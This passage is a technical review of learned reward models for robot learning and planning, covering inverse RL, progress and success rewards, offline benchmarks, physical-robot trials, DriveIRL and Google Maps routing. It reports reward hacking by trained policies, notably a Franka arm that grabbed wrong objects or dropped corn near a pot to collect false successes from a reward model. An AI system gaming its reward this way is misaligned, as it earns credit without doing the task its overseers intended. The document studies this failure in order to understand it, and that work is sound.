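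The search gives higher scores to formulas that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random movement would. If all n demonstrations satisfy a formula and random movement satisfies it with probability q, its score is n × ln(1/q). A formula that is always true scores 0. With five demonstrations, a formula that random movement satisfies half the time scores 3.5, and a formula that it satisfies 1% of the time scores 23. The search took 95 seconds and found the intended rule.

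The researchers also ran maximum-entropy IRL on a version of the task without the water. The learned reward led the robot safely to a charging tile. When they removed one of the charging tiles, the path with the highest total reward under the same reward function went through the lava. Other rewards can outweigh a numerical penalty for lava when the map changes, but a path that touches lava violates the formula on any map.

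An engineer still has to supply the colours and the grammar for the formula. The score also favours the strictest rule that fits. If all five demonstrations happened to pass a particular tile, a formula in the list that required this could score higher than the intended one. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) later removed the need for a fixed list of candidates and identified tasks from only one or two demonstrations.

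### A full mug of coffee

Suppose a robot has to put a full mug of coffee on a coaster. In 20 demonstrations, a person starts from the left side of the table and carries the mug slowly and upright around a laptop.

A success classifier trained on the final images learns that the mug should be on the coaster. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the end, a careful 30-step route is worth 0.99³⁰ = 0.74, and a 10-step dash across the laptop is worth 0.90. Training therefore favours the dash, even if it spills coffee on the keyboard, as long as the spill doesn't lower the classifier's score. The final images also don't show how hard the gripper squeezed the mug or how fast it moved. IRL does better if its inputs include tilt and speed, because all 20 demonstrated paths keep both low.

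If the mug starts on the right side of the table instead, the IRL reward may give the robot little guidance, because it may be high only along the demonstrated paths, like the X-shaped reward in the simulated tests. The classifier still works because a mug on the coaster looks the same wherever it started.

A VLM shown the whole attempt may still miss the spill. *SOLE-R1* lists brief events among the things VLMs commonly miss. Demo2Reward gives its judge only five images per attempt, and some of the instructions it finds tell the judge to ignore the arm's motion.

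The two approaches also need different kinds of data. Finn and colleagues collected 25 to 30 demonstrations per task for IRL by moving the robot's arm. Singh and colleagues needed more examples, but these were photographs and yes-or-no answers, which take less skill to provide. Demo2Reward needs only a few demonstrations because it uses a VLM already trained on a vast amount of other data.

Goal-based rewards have the same basic weakness as IRL rewards outside their training distribution. For example, a frozen classifier is no better protected against errors in a new kitchen than a frozen IRL reward.

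An engineer can take the goal from the final images and the restrictions from the demonstrated paths. In *From Demonstrations to Task-Space Specifications* (2020), a robot has to return a pepper shaker to its place next to the salt, and the method infers from the paths which objects the robot should keep away from. A rule such as "keep the mug upright" would apply on both sides of the table. But if the laptop was never near the shortest route in the demonstrations, the paths don't show whether the person was avoiding it.

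## Offline tests of reward models trained on large video collections

Most of the learned rewards described so far cover a single task or a few related ones, so each new task needs its own demonstrations or photographs. Since 2025, several research groups have each trained one reward model on videos of many tasks and robots. The model receives a video and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and returns a score. If the training videos are varied enough, a new kitchen will probably resemble some in them, so the robot should meet fewer off-distribution situations.

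Researchers mostly test these models *offline*, by comparing the models' scores for recorded attempts with human labels or known outcomes. Such tests take few resources and can cover dozens of robots. But the recordings are fixed, whereas training a policy on a model's scores would push it towards behaviour that the model scores too highly.

### Elapsed time as a label

Labelling progress by hand in every frame of a large collection would take far too long. Most methods therefore use the same time-based labels as the touch reward TaRL, which give frame t of a successful T-frame demonstration a progress of t/T. A network that predicts these labels provides a *progress reward*. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained such a network, R, by minimising

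Σ (R(frames 1 to t, instruction) − t/T)²

over the frames of each demonstration. They used five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled from many robotics laboratories. Other models have different targets. VLAC, for example, predicts whether progress rose or fell between two images, and by how much, according to the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026).

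Time is only a rough guide to progress. If someone closing a drawer spends 40 of 60 frames reaching for the handle, a hand on the handle counts as two thirds of the task. Progress and time also rise together in every successful demonstration, so a network can predict the labels well just by estimating how much of the video has passed. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when they gave the network the position of every frame in the sequence. The correlation between its scores and time in new demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but its accuracy in ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They therefore marked only the position of the first frame.

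### Failures made from successes

Training a reward model only on successes does not teach it to give failures low scores. Robot video collections contain few failures, because people usually record demonstrations for policies to imitate. Researchers therefore turn some of the successes into failures.

Like TaRL, ReWiND plays part of a demonstration backwards with falling progress labels. A rewound grasp looks like a gripper dropping a cup. When Zhang and colleagues left out the rewound videos, the ranking score on 17 unfamiliar simulated tasks fell from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation with time on the training demonstrations did not reveal this drop, since it was 1.00 with or without the rewound videos.

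ReWiND also pairs instructions with videos of unrelated tasks and sets the progress label to 0. Such mismatches are often easy to detect, since closing a drawer looks nothing like folding a towel. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates subtler ones. A VLM describes a successful video, and a language model then writes instructions that the same video would satisfy only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf earns partial credit, and an instruction to clean the pot earns none. A VLM then checks the labels and removes those that don't fit the video. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos off before the task is finished.

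All these methods reuse frames from successful demonstrations, so they can't produce images of failures such as a window swinging open or a cup in pieces. Those images have to come from recordings of real failures, which rarely have progress labels. RoboArena, a collection of robot policy trials, is an exception because human evaluators scored each attempt.

### Five-point scores for whole attempts

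RoboReward gives each attempt a single score, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. Lee and colleagues trained two versions, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 examples from Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. They then compared 22 models on 2,831 episodes whose labels people had checked. No task description appeared in both the training and the test data.

The larger RoboReward had the lowest mean error, at 0.665 points. The general-purpose model GPT-5 mini came close with 0.691, followed by GPT-5 with 0.811 and the smaller RoboReward with 0.845.

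The errors behind these averages vary widely between robots. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one laboratory's recordings and 1.366 on another's. The larger RoboReward model did best overall, but its error was 1.394 on a two-armed xArm robot. The overall ranking is therefore of little use to an engineer working with one particular robot.

Training on synthetic failures greatly reduced the error on this benchmark. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller model without them, its error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Leaving out only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. But on the RoboArena episodes, where the failures are real, the error was 0.797 without synthetic failures and 0.806 with them.

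The overall error hardly reflects this result because it averages over data sources, and the 1,000 RoboArena episodes count for only about a twentieth of it. The other sources originally contained only successes, so all their failures come from the same relabelling and shortening that produced the training data. Without synthetic failures, the training data also contained almost nothing but top scores for robots outside RoboArena, so the model may have learned to give those robots a 5. The experiment shows that a reward model needs examples of failure for each kind of robot it will score, but not that artificial failures prepare it for real ones.

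### Learning from comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, found a use for failed attempts that have no progress labels. Nobody knows how far each attempt got, but a successful demonstration of the same task is certainly better. Their model, Robometer, minimises the sum of three losses:

- The *progress loss* compares the predicted progress in each frame of a demonstration with t/T.
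- The *success loss* compares a prediction of whether the task is complete with a label that is 1 in the last frame and 0 before it.
- The *preference loss* is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the better of two videos being the better one.

The preference loss is 0.11 if the model gives a demonstration a 90% chance of being better than a failed attempt, and 2.30 if it gives a 10% chance. Other pairs contrast a video of the requested task with one of a different task, or a normal clip with a rewound one. Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

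The training data contain over one million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. For the main test, Liang and colleagues collected 976 new trajectories at three institutions. These cover six embodiments, including human hands, and three of the six do not appear in the training data.

The ranking score is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64 in the paper's results table (the text says 0.66), compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.47 for the larger one. If there are no ties, 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.50 means 75%. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so about a third of its lead over the smaller RoboReward model came from the method and the rest from the larger collection. The larger RoboReward model was more accurate than the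 smaller one on RoboReward's own benchmark but ranked attempts slightly worse here.

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to detect failures in 100 attempts by a Franka arm, 70 of which had failed. Half the failures were irreversible, such as spills, and in the other half the robot stalled or stopped too soon. Robometer had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. Its lowest score was 0.58, on folding a towel. F1 normally combines the share of attempts flagged as failures that had actually failed with the share of failures found. By that definition, flagging every attempt would score 0.82 here. But VLAC flagged most attempts and scored zero on five of the seven tasks, so the researchers evidently used a version that penalises false alarms more.

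Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or how firmly the gripper holds an object, so it may miss a failure until its effects are visible. Liang and colleagues also warn that it may misjudge rare failures unlike those in its training data.

### Why correlation with time misleads

Many papers report how closely a model's scores correlate with time on successful videos, because this test needs no human labels. A model that ignored the images and returned t/T, the fraction of the video elapsed, would have a correlation of 1, but it would also give every failed attempt the maximum score at the end.

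Liang and colleagues show how much this matters by adding parts of their method one at a time. The table gives results on the 976 new trajectories.

| Training | Correlation with time on successes | Ranking of attempts | Final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

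The correlation with time barely changes, while the ranking score doubles. In a smaller experiment on simulated tasks, adding comparisons lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.90 but raised the ranking score from 0.63 to 0.74. Someone who chose a model by correlation would have picked the worse one. Policies trained on two of these tasks learned fastest with the model that had the best ranking score.

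The correlation is even less informative for recent general-purpose models. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on the Robometer benchmark. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 both reached a correlation of 0.997 on unfamiliar videos, but GPT-6 Astra's ranking score was 0.823 and Kimi K3's was 0.635.

### Newer models

Leng and colleagues work at NVIDIA, and their FLORA is unrelated to the program-writing method of the same name. Its reward model, Flora-Rewarder, learned from human labels of how well robots carried out each action, as well as from scores for whole attempts. It reduced the mean error on the RoboReward benchmark to 0.400, compared with 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra. On ranking, it scored 0.720, above every specialised model in the comparison but below GPT-6 Astra. The best model for ranking attempts by unfamiliar robots is therefore now a general-purpose one. (For the older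 specialised models, Leng and colleagues took the scores from earlier publications, so the test conditions may differ.)

Finding the moment of failure is harder than judging a whole attempt. On 40 recordings of two-armed robots, people labelled each half-second step as normal, suboptimal or a failure. Flora-Rewarder found 53.3% of the failure steps but also labelled about 11% of the normal steps as failures. None of the general-purpose models found more than 11.7% of the failure steps, and GPT-6 Astra found none. Astra was nearly as good as Flora-Rewarder at detecting steps that were either suboptimal or failures, so it probably labelled the failures as suboptimal. NVIDIA built both the benchmark and Flora-Rewarder, which had been trained on similar labels.

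*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the time labels altogether. An engineer chooses a few frames from one demonstration and says how much progress each represents, for example 0%, 20% and 100% for closing a drawer. The model, Yuheng, estimates the probability that the current image matches each frame, then averages the percentages, weighted by these probabilities. If the image has a 50% chance of matching the second frame and a 50% chance of matching the third, progress is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 100% = 60%. For training, other AI models wrote a scoring guide for each task and gave frames from 16,321 successful, mediocre and failed attempts labels that can stay level or fall.

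On a test of 1,101 recordings, 60% of them unsuccessful, the larger version of Yuheng had an average error of 9.8 percentage points, compared with 24.6 for a version trained on time labels. This comparison overstates the effect of the labels, because the time-labelled version also trained only on successes.

Even so, the test shows that older models judge progress less accurately in failed attempts. Robometer ordered 80% of frame pairs correctly within successful attempts, but only 63% within unsuccessful ones. In one recording, a robot lifts a fork and then drops it outside the box where it belongs, and the benchmark's progress label falls from 70% to 0%. Yuheng's estimate fell to 3%, while Robometer's was 71%.

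Yuheng had two advantages over Robometer on this benchmark. It received reference frames, while Robometer received only an instruction. The same procedure also produced Yuheng's training labels and the benchmark's labels, although people checked the latter. GPT-6 Astra, which received the same reference frames as Yuheng, scored 75.5 overall, compared with Yuheng's 75.7.

### Reversed videos, failed repairs and altered instructions

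A reward model may rank finished attempts well but still give misleading scores during an attempt. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 2,792 recordings of 35 two-armed tasks, some simulated and some real. The table shows results for four models that received no demonstrations of the tasks.

| Model | Forward video | Forward, then reversed | Repeated scenes | Altered instructions | Failure and repair |
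|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 94 | 25 | 91 | 26% | 16% |
| Robometer | 86 | 89 | 2 | 29% | 25% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 94 | 83 | 91 | 70% | 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | 96 | 90 | 47% | 33% |

The first three columns give correlations multiplied by 100. In the second, the video plays forwards and then backwards, so the score should rise and then fall. TOPReward, which uses a general VLM's estimate of the probability that the task is complete, tends to keep rising as time passes. The third column uses tasks in which the robot returns to similar-looking positions after doing more of the work, as when a window-cleaning robot brings the cloth back to the same corner for another stroke. Robometer's score is almost unrelated to progress on these tasks, perhaps partly because it processes only a small sample of frames.

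The researchers altered each instruction by changing the object, the action, the placement or a condition such as which arm to use, and kept the video the same. A model passed if its score rose more for the original instruction than for any of the four altered ones, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. Robometer passed 82% of the time when the wrong instructions came from other tasks, but only 29% with these subtler changes. When only the object changed, it ranked the right instruction higher 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A robot trained with Robometer could therefore learn to pick up the wrong object.

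RoboReward had been trained on subtly wrong instructions, which seems to have helped. It gave both instructions the same score on its five-point scale in about half the cases where the object changed, and the test counts these ties as errors. When the scores differed, the larger version scored the right instruction higher about 70% of the time, and the smaller version did so 90% of the time.

The last column tests errors that the robot ignores, repairs or fails to repair. For a failed repair, for example, the score should fall with the error, rise during the attempted repair and fall again once the attempt fails. A model gets credit only if every direction is right, so guessing each direction at random would earn about 17%. The best result in the study was 39%, from a version of Robo-Dopamine that also received one demonstration of the task. None of the models reliably distinguishes a robot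 that is fixing a mistake from one that only appears to be.

A single demonstration can help a model with a new task, but it helps less when the surroundings change. Training on one demonstration per task raised the pass rate of ProcVLM, a small model, from 14% to 51% on the altered-instruction test. With different lighting, clutter and scenery, the pass rate rose from 16% to 39%.

### Accurate scores and successful policies

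Offline tests are useful only if a better result leads to a better policy. Lee and colleagues checked this on three simulated tasks. They saved one reward model at several stages of its training, measured each version's error on new attempts, and used each version to train policies. The correlation between reward accuracy and policy success was 0.83. They conclude that offline accuracy is an effective guide to how well a reward will train a policy.

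This result is consistent with the theorem by Fluri and colleagues that a reward model can have a tiny average error and still produce a policy that fails completely. The theorem shows only that such failures are possible, and the correlation comes from a few particular models. A correlation of 0.83 also leaves about 31% of the variation in success unexplained.

Several features of the experiment made the worst case less likely. The versions came from one model, so they probably made similar mistakes. The training algorithm only steered a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, which leaves less room for strange behaviour than training from scratch. Each attempt received a single score, so a robot couldn't collect more reward by lingering near completion.

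The mean error doesn't show which attempts a reward model scores wrongly. Suppose two models each score 100 attempts on the five-point scale. The first is wrong by one point on 20 attempts that have nothing in common. The second gives a 5 instead of a 1 to the five attempts in which the robot pushes the object out of the camera's view, and scores the other 95 correctly. Both have a mean error of 0.2. A policy trained on the first model would probably learn the task, while one trained on the second could learn to push objects out of view.

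False successes are especially harmful early in training, when real successes are rare. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) argues that a reward model for reinforcement learning therefore needs high *precision*, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded. Suppose a new policy succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, and the reward model accepts four of the successes and four of the 95 failures. It has judged 95% of the attempts correctly, but half of the attempts it rewards are failures.

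## Trials on physical robots and vehicles

The most direct test of a learned reward is to use it to train a policy on a physical robot, then count how often the policy succeeds. These trials are slow because somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, so researchers often report only one or two tasks, with about 20 test attempts per policy.

In an early trial, *Learning on the Job*, Nair, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a robot on data from 50 connectors and then tested it on new ones. The learned reward generalised to these more easily than the policy did, so a robot that missed a new socket could practise and use the reward to tell which attempts had worked. This is plausible, because a fully inserted plug looks similar for many connectors, while steering it into the socket depends on its exact shape. But the new connectors closely resembled the old ones. Recent trials use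 reward models meant to cover almost any task.

### A toy monkey and a drawer

Lee and colleagues tested the larger RoboReward model on a WidowX, a small six-jointed arm. The arm started with a policy that had learned many tasks from demonstrations. In one task the arm had to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel, and in another it had to pull open a drawer. It practised each task for 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts, and received a single reward at the end of each attempt.

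The researchers repeated this with three sources of reward. A person gave 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. RoboReward gave a score from 1 to 5, and so did Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for reasoning about robots. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward during practice | Monkey onto towel | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
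| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's improvement over the starting policy is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between RoboReward and the human rewards is less certain, because if the two monkey policies were equally good, they would still differ by at least five successes in 20 in about one comparison in five. Each policy was trained once and tested 20 times, so the trials don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

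Some of Gemini's scoring mistakes were obvious. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but only 2 to one in which the robot opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper was still holding a monkey above the towel. When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe the first video, it generated a description in which the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. It had apparently filled in what usually happens when a gripper approaches a handle.

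The two models ranked in the same order as in the offline tests, where Gemini's mean error was about a third higher than RoboReward's. With only two models, this is weak evidence that offline accuracy predicts success on a robot. Including GPT-5 mini, which was almost as accurate as RoboReward offline, would have made the comparison more informative.

The training algorithm, DSRL, also made these trials easier for the reward models. The starting policy is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by refining random noise step by step. DSRL leaves this policy unchanged and trains a second one to choose the noise. The robot can therefore take only actions that the starting policy could have produced, and most of these resemble the demonstrations. The results show that RoboReward can improve a policy that has already partly learned the task, but they don't show that it could safely guide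 one that starts from random movements.

### Full reward for the wrong object

Liang and colleagues also used DSRL to test Robometer on a Franka arm at a cluttered table. Their starting policy, π₀, had learned from a large collection of Franka demonstrations. In the first task, the robot had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. After 10,000 steps of practice, or about 40 minutes, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer, compared with 55% with the smaller RoboReward model.

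In the second task, the robot had to put a piece of corn into a pot in the dish rack, then put the lid on. Practice with Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while practice with RoboReward left it at 20%. With 20 trials per policy, the gap on this task is much more convincing than the gap on the first, which would appear by chance about 8% of the time.

The gap arose mainly because RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot handled the wrong object. During practice on the bowl task, it reported 51 successes, 45 of them false. Robometer reported 18, all real.

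These false successes were especially harmful because an attempt ended as soon as the reward model detected a success, or after 240 steps if it detected none. At each step, the robot received the model's progress score, between 0 and 1, minus 1. Suppose the progress score averages 0.5, so the robot loses half a point per step. If it needs 120 steps to put the bowl on the table, it loses 60 points. If it picks up a cup after 60 steps and the model registers a success, it loses only 30. The robot therefore scores higher by grabbing the nearest object that the model will count as a success.

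The two-stage task had a similar loophole. The robot lost an extra point per step until RoboReward scored the corn as being in the pot. But it often gave the top score when the corn had landed near the pot, which moved the robot on to the second stage. After training, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. This was reward hacking on a physical robot, with a reward model that had worked well for Lee and colleagues.

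The comparison has some weaknesses. Robometer's developers ran it, and they tested the smaller RoboReward model because it had ranked attempts better in their offline tests. Lee and colleagues had used the larger one. RoboReward was also trained to score a whole attempt once, at the end, but here its score could end an attempt at any point. Repeated checks make a false success more likely. If each check has a 2% chance of producing one, and the errors are independent, an attempt with 30 checks has a 45% chance of at least one.

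Robometer's clean record also comes from one table. Its weak results with swapped objects in the RoboValue tests suggest that it might make the same mistake when objects look more alike. In those tests, RoboReward often gave the right and wrong objects equal scores. If both scores are 5, a robot gets full credit for the wrong object, which could explain many of the 45 false successes.

The reward models scored the attempts automatically, but people still reset the scene after each one, tidying anything the robot had knocked over. The trials therefore didn't test Robometer on the mess that a robot working alone would gradually create. Forty minutes is also a short time for training to expose a flaw in the reward, and a trial can end before a late decline like the one Karwowski and colleagues saw in simulation.

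Robometer also helped a robot learn from recordings, without any new practice. Liang and colleagues recorded successful and failed attempts on an SO-101, a type of robot arm that was not in Robometer's training data. They used the recordings to train policies to put bread in an oven and a red bowl on a blue plate. On average, policies trained with Robometer's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

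The researchers attribute this to frequent feedback. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for only 0.5% of its value, so a robot that receives a reward only at the end learns almost nothing about its early actions. Robometer scores every frame, and it worked best at this low discount factor. The researchers tried three discount factors for each type of reward and reported the best policy, so the alternatives were not limited to a discount factor that suited them poorly.

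### Learning a reward from the robot's own attempts

Robometer and RoboReward learned mainly from successful demonstrations, with failures added to make them more reliable. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against starting from successful demonstrations, because a model built on expert demonstrations is least reliable on the many failures and clumsy successes a robot produces in training. Their reward model, eVTA₀, learns from those attempts instead.

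For each moment in an attempt, eVTA₀ estimates the probability that the robot will succeed, given what has happened so far. This probability differs from progress through the task. A robot that has just picked up a shuttlecock may be halfway through, but if its grip is loose, it will probably fail.

The only labels are the final outcomes, 1 for success and 0 for failure. One could give every frame the label of its attempt, but then a perfect approach would count as a failure whenever the robot dropped the object later. eVTA₀ instead uses *bootstrapping*, in which each estimate learns from the next one:

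- At the last step, the target is the outcome.
- At every earlier step, the target is the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the model gives after seeing one more frame.

Bootstrapping works because a correct probability must equal the average of the probabilities that can follow it. Suppose 60% of grasps are firm and succeed 90% of the time, while the other 40% are loose and succeed 15% of the time. Just before the difference becomes visible, the probability of success is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60. In this way, information about the outcome spreads backwards through the attempt one step at a time. In simulation, the estimates' correlation with time in expert demonstrations was 0.84 with bootstrapping, compared with 0.37 when every frame was labelled with the final outcome.

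The robot's reward at each step is the estimated probability minus 1. If the reward were the probability itself, a robot could collect 0.9 per step by waiting just short of success, like the "forever" wiping policy. With the subtraction, it receives −0.1 per step for waiting there. This encourages the robot to finish, but it could also encourage it to fail quickly if failing ended the attempt early.

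In the physical trials, a Franka arm had to pick up a carrot from a moving conveyor and put it on a plate, and, in a separate task, place one shuttlecock on top of another. The researchers used 50 attempts by the starting policy to train the reward model, eVTA₀, and then to improve the policy. The improved policy made 50 more attempts, and they updated both again. For comparison, they also trained the reward model and policy once on all 100 attempts.

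The table shows successes in the final tests. The altered conditions changed the carrot's distance or rotation, or the shuttlecock's position or colour.

| Test | Starting policy | One update | Two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot, familiar conditions | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Carrot, altered conditions | 8 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Shuttlecock, familiar conditions | 21 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
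| Shuttlecock, altered conditions | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the altered conditions, success across the two tasks clearly improved, from 17 to 33 out of 45. With the shuttlecock, the gain came entirely from new positions, where the robot went from no successes in ten trials to seven. The advantage of two updates over one is less certain, because it amounts to ten more successes in 100 trials, all from the same few training runs.

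Only the reward model is "demonstration-free". The starting policies had learned from 20 demonstrations of the carrot task and 60 of the shuttlecock task, and without some early successes eVTA₀ would have had little to learn from. Each attempt also needed a label for its outcome. The trials show that the policy improved in conditions its demonstrations did not cover, but they do not show how well eVTA₀ would judge conditions that were also missing from the practice attempts.

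A success probability is also a weaker kind of reward than the one Ng and Russell had in mind. It describes how likely a particular policy is to succeed, so it changes when the policy does. If a window-cleaning robot always drops its squeegee, eVTA₀ will learn that picking up the squeegee leads to failure, even if a more skilful robot would clean best with it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward is equivalent to a *value function*, the standard estimate of future reward, when the only true reward is for success and there is no discounting. The success labels define the task, and an engineer would need to reuse them for another robot.

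The physical trials did not include Robometer, but a simulated comparison did. On the hardest set of tasks, eVTA₀ raised a policy's success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while Robometer lowered it by 13.8. Wu and colleagues found that, without extra training, Robometer's scores had almost no correlation with time in the demonstrations they used, but Liang and colleagues had measured correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 on tasks from the same two simulators. The teams probably ran the model differently, so the size of eVTA₀'s advantage is uncertain.

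RoboReward, Robometer and eVTA₀ each performed best in their own developers' tests. An independent team would need to compare them on the same robot, with the same starting policy and the same rules for ending an attempt, to establish which reward is best.

### Driving on the Las Vegas Strip

A car in traffic can't practise by trial and error as these arms did. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the need for it by giving the learned reward a small job. Their planner, DriveIRL, works in three stages:

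1. A hand-written program proposes 50 to 150 paths for the next few seconds. They all follow the planned route, with accelerations from hard braking to a moderate speed-up.
2. A safety filter removes dangerous proposals. For each one, it assumes that the car follows the path for one second and then brakes firmly, while all other vehicles brake hard. It rejects the path if the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 metres.
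3. A neural network scores the remaining paths, and the car follows the best one.

The network is the only learned part, and it is trained with maximum-entropy IRL. This method involves a sum over all paths, which methods for robot arms can only estimate, but here the sum covers at most about 150 proposals. The network's inputs include the time to a possible collision, the distance to the car ahead, the speed limit and ride smoothness.

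The design also protects the reward from being exploited. The engineers limited the paths that DriveIRL's network has to score, so the reward doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. For example, the first stage doesn't propose paths across the pavement, so the network never has to score one. A reward model for a window-cleaning robot, by contrast, has to score an open window correctly because the robot can open one.

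The training data was about 556 hours of human driving in Las Vegas. The team left out lane changes because it mainly wanted the car to follow traffic well. So that training covered small errors, the researchers randomly shifted the car's starting position and speed. Without these shifts, the tailgating rate in a replay of recorded traffic rose from 0.015 to 0.055.

The replay tests give some idea of what each stage contributes, although the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting to the car. The collision rate was 0.003 for the learned scoring alone, 0.001 with the safety filter, and 0.005 for a standard hand-written rule for following traffic. The reward's clearest contribution was to make the car drive more like a person. The learned scoring stayed much closer to what the human driver had done than the hand-written rule did, but the rule gave a more comfortable ride.

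The learned reward is hard to separate from the hand-written filter even in training, and some of its safety comes from that filter. The human's exact path is never among the proposals, so the network learns from the nearest proposal. When the researchers no longer required that proposal to pass the filter, the collision rate in a replay test rose from 0.001 to 0.036.

The team then tested DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip, among dense traffic and busy hotel entrances, with a trained operator ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. The operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. The test rules required the other takeovers, at places such as construction zones and bus stops. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the rules required every takeover.

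This was an achievement for a learned reward in 2022, but 15.7 miles of autonomous driving is too little to show that the car was safe or that the filter prevented the undesired behaviour. If the two incidents had happened at random points in those miles, both would have fallen in the unfiltered part about 31% of the time. Having no incidents in the 6.9 miles with the filter on is also compatible with a true rate of almost one every two miles. Phan-Minh and colleagues did not run a hand-written planner on the same route, so the road test doesn't show how much of the car's performance came from the learned reward.

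### Routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a much larger application, which involves no robot. To recommend routes, Google learned a reward from its users' trips. The road network has about 200 million states, over 600 times as many as the Pittsburgh network in the study by Ziebart and colleagues. The reward scores each road segment from features such as expected travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type.

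Google learns a reward instead of a policy because it can reuse the reward for any destination, as Ng and Russell's argument implies. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of turns would need a separate set of entries for each of the 200 million possible destinations. The reward for driving along a road is the same wherever the driver is going, so Google can compute it once per segment, store the results and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for any request.

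Training was still difficult because maximum-entropy IRL has to evaluate every possible route. The researchers' algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, does this only near the route the driver took. For a set number of steps, it evaluates all the alternatives with their probabilities, then assumes that the driver takes the best remaining route. The algorithm becomes maximum-entropy IRL if the number of steps is unlimited, and a faster, margin-based method if it is zero. The researchers also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each.

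For car journeys worldwide, the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8% with the earlier hand-designed costs to 49.6%, which is the 16% relative improvement the paper reports. The average overlap between the two routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. For two-wheelers, which the researchers could test only in a smaller set of cities, exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

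The type of reward made more difference than the choice of algorithm. In those same cities, the new algorithm matched 50.3% of car routes and maximum-entropy IRL matched 50.1% when both used the most flexible type of reward. With a simple weighted sum of the features as the reward, maximum-entropy IRL matched only 45.2%.

These results are strong evidence that a learned reward can generalise to new starting points and destinations when everything else stays the same. But route planning lacks most of the difficulties that robots face. The map lists every state in advance, turning left reliably puts the driver on the road to the left, and the search algorithm always finds the route with the highest reward. The reward for a road segment is never positive, so a route can't gain reward by looping. If the reward overrates a road, the driver may lose a few minutes, but they can see if the road is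 flooded and choose another.
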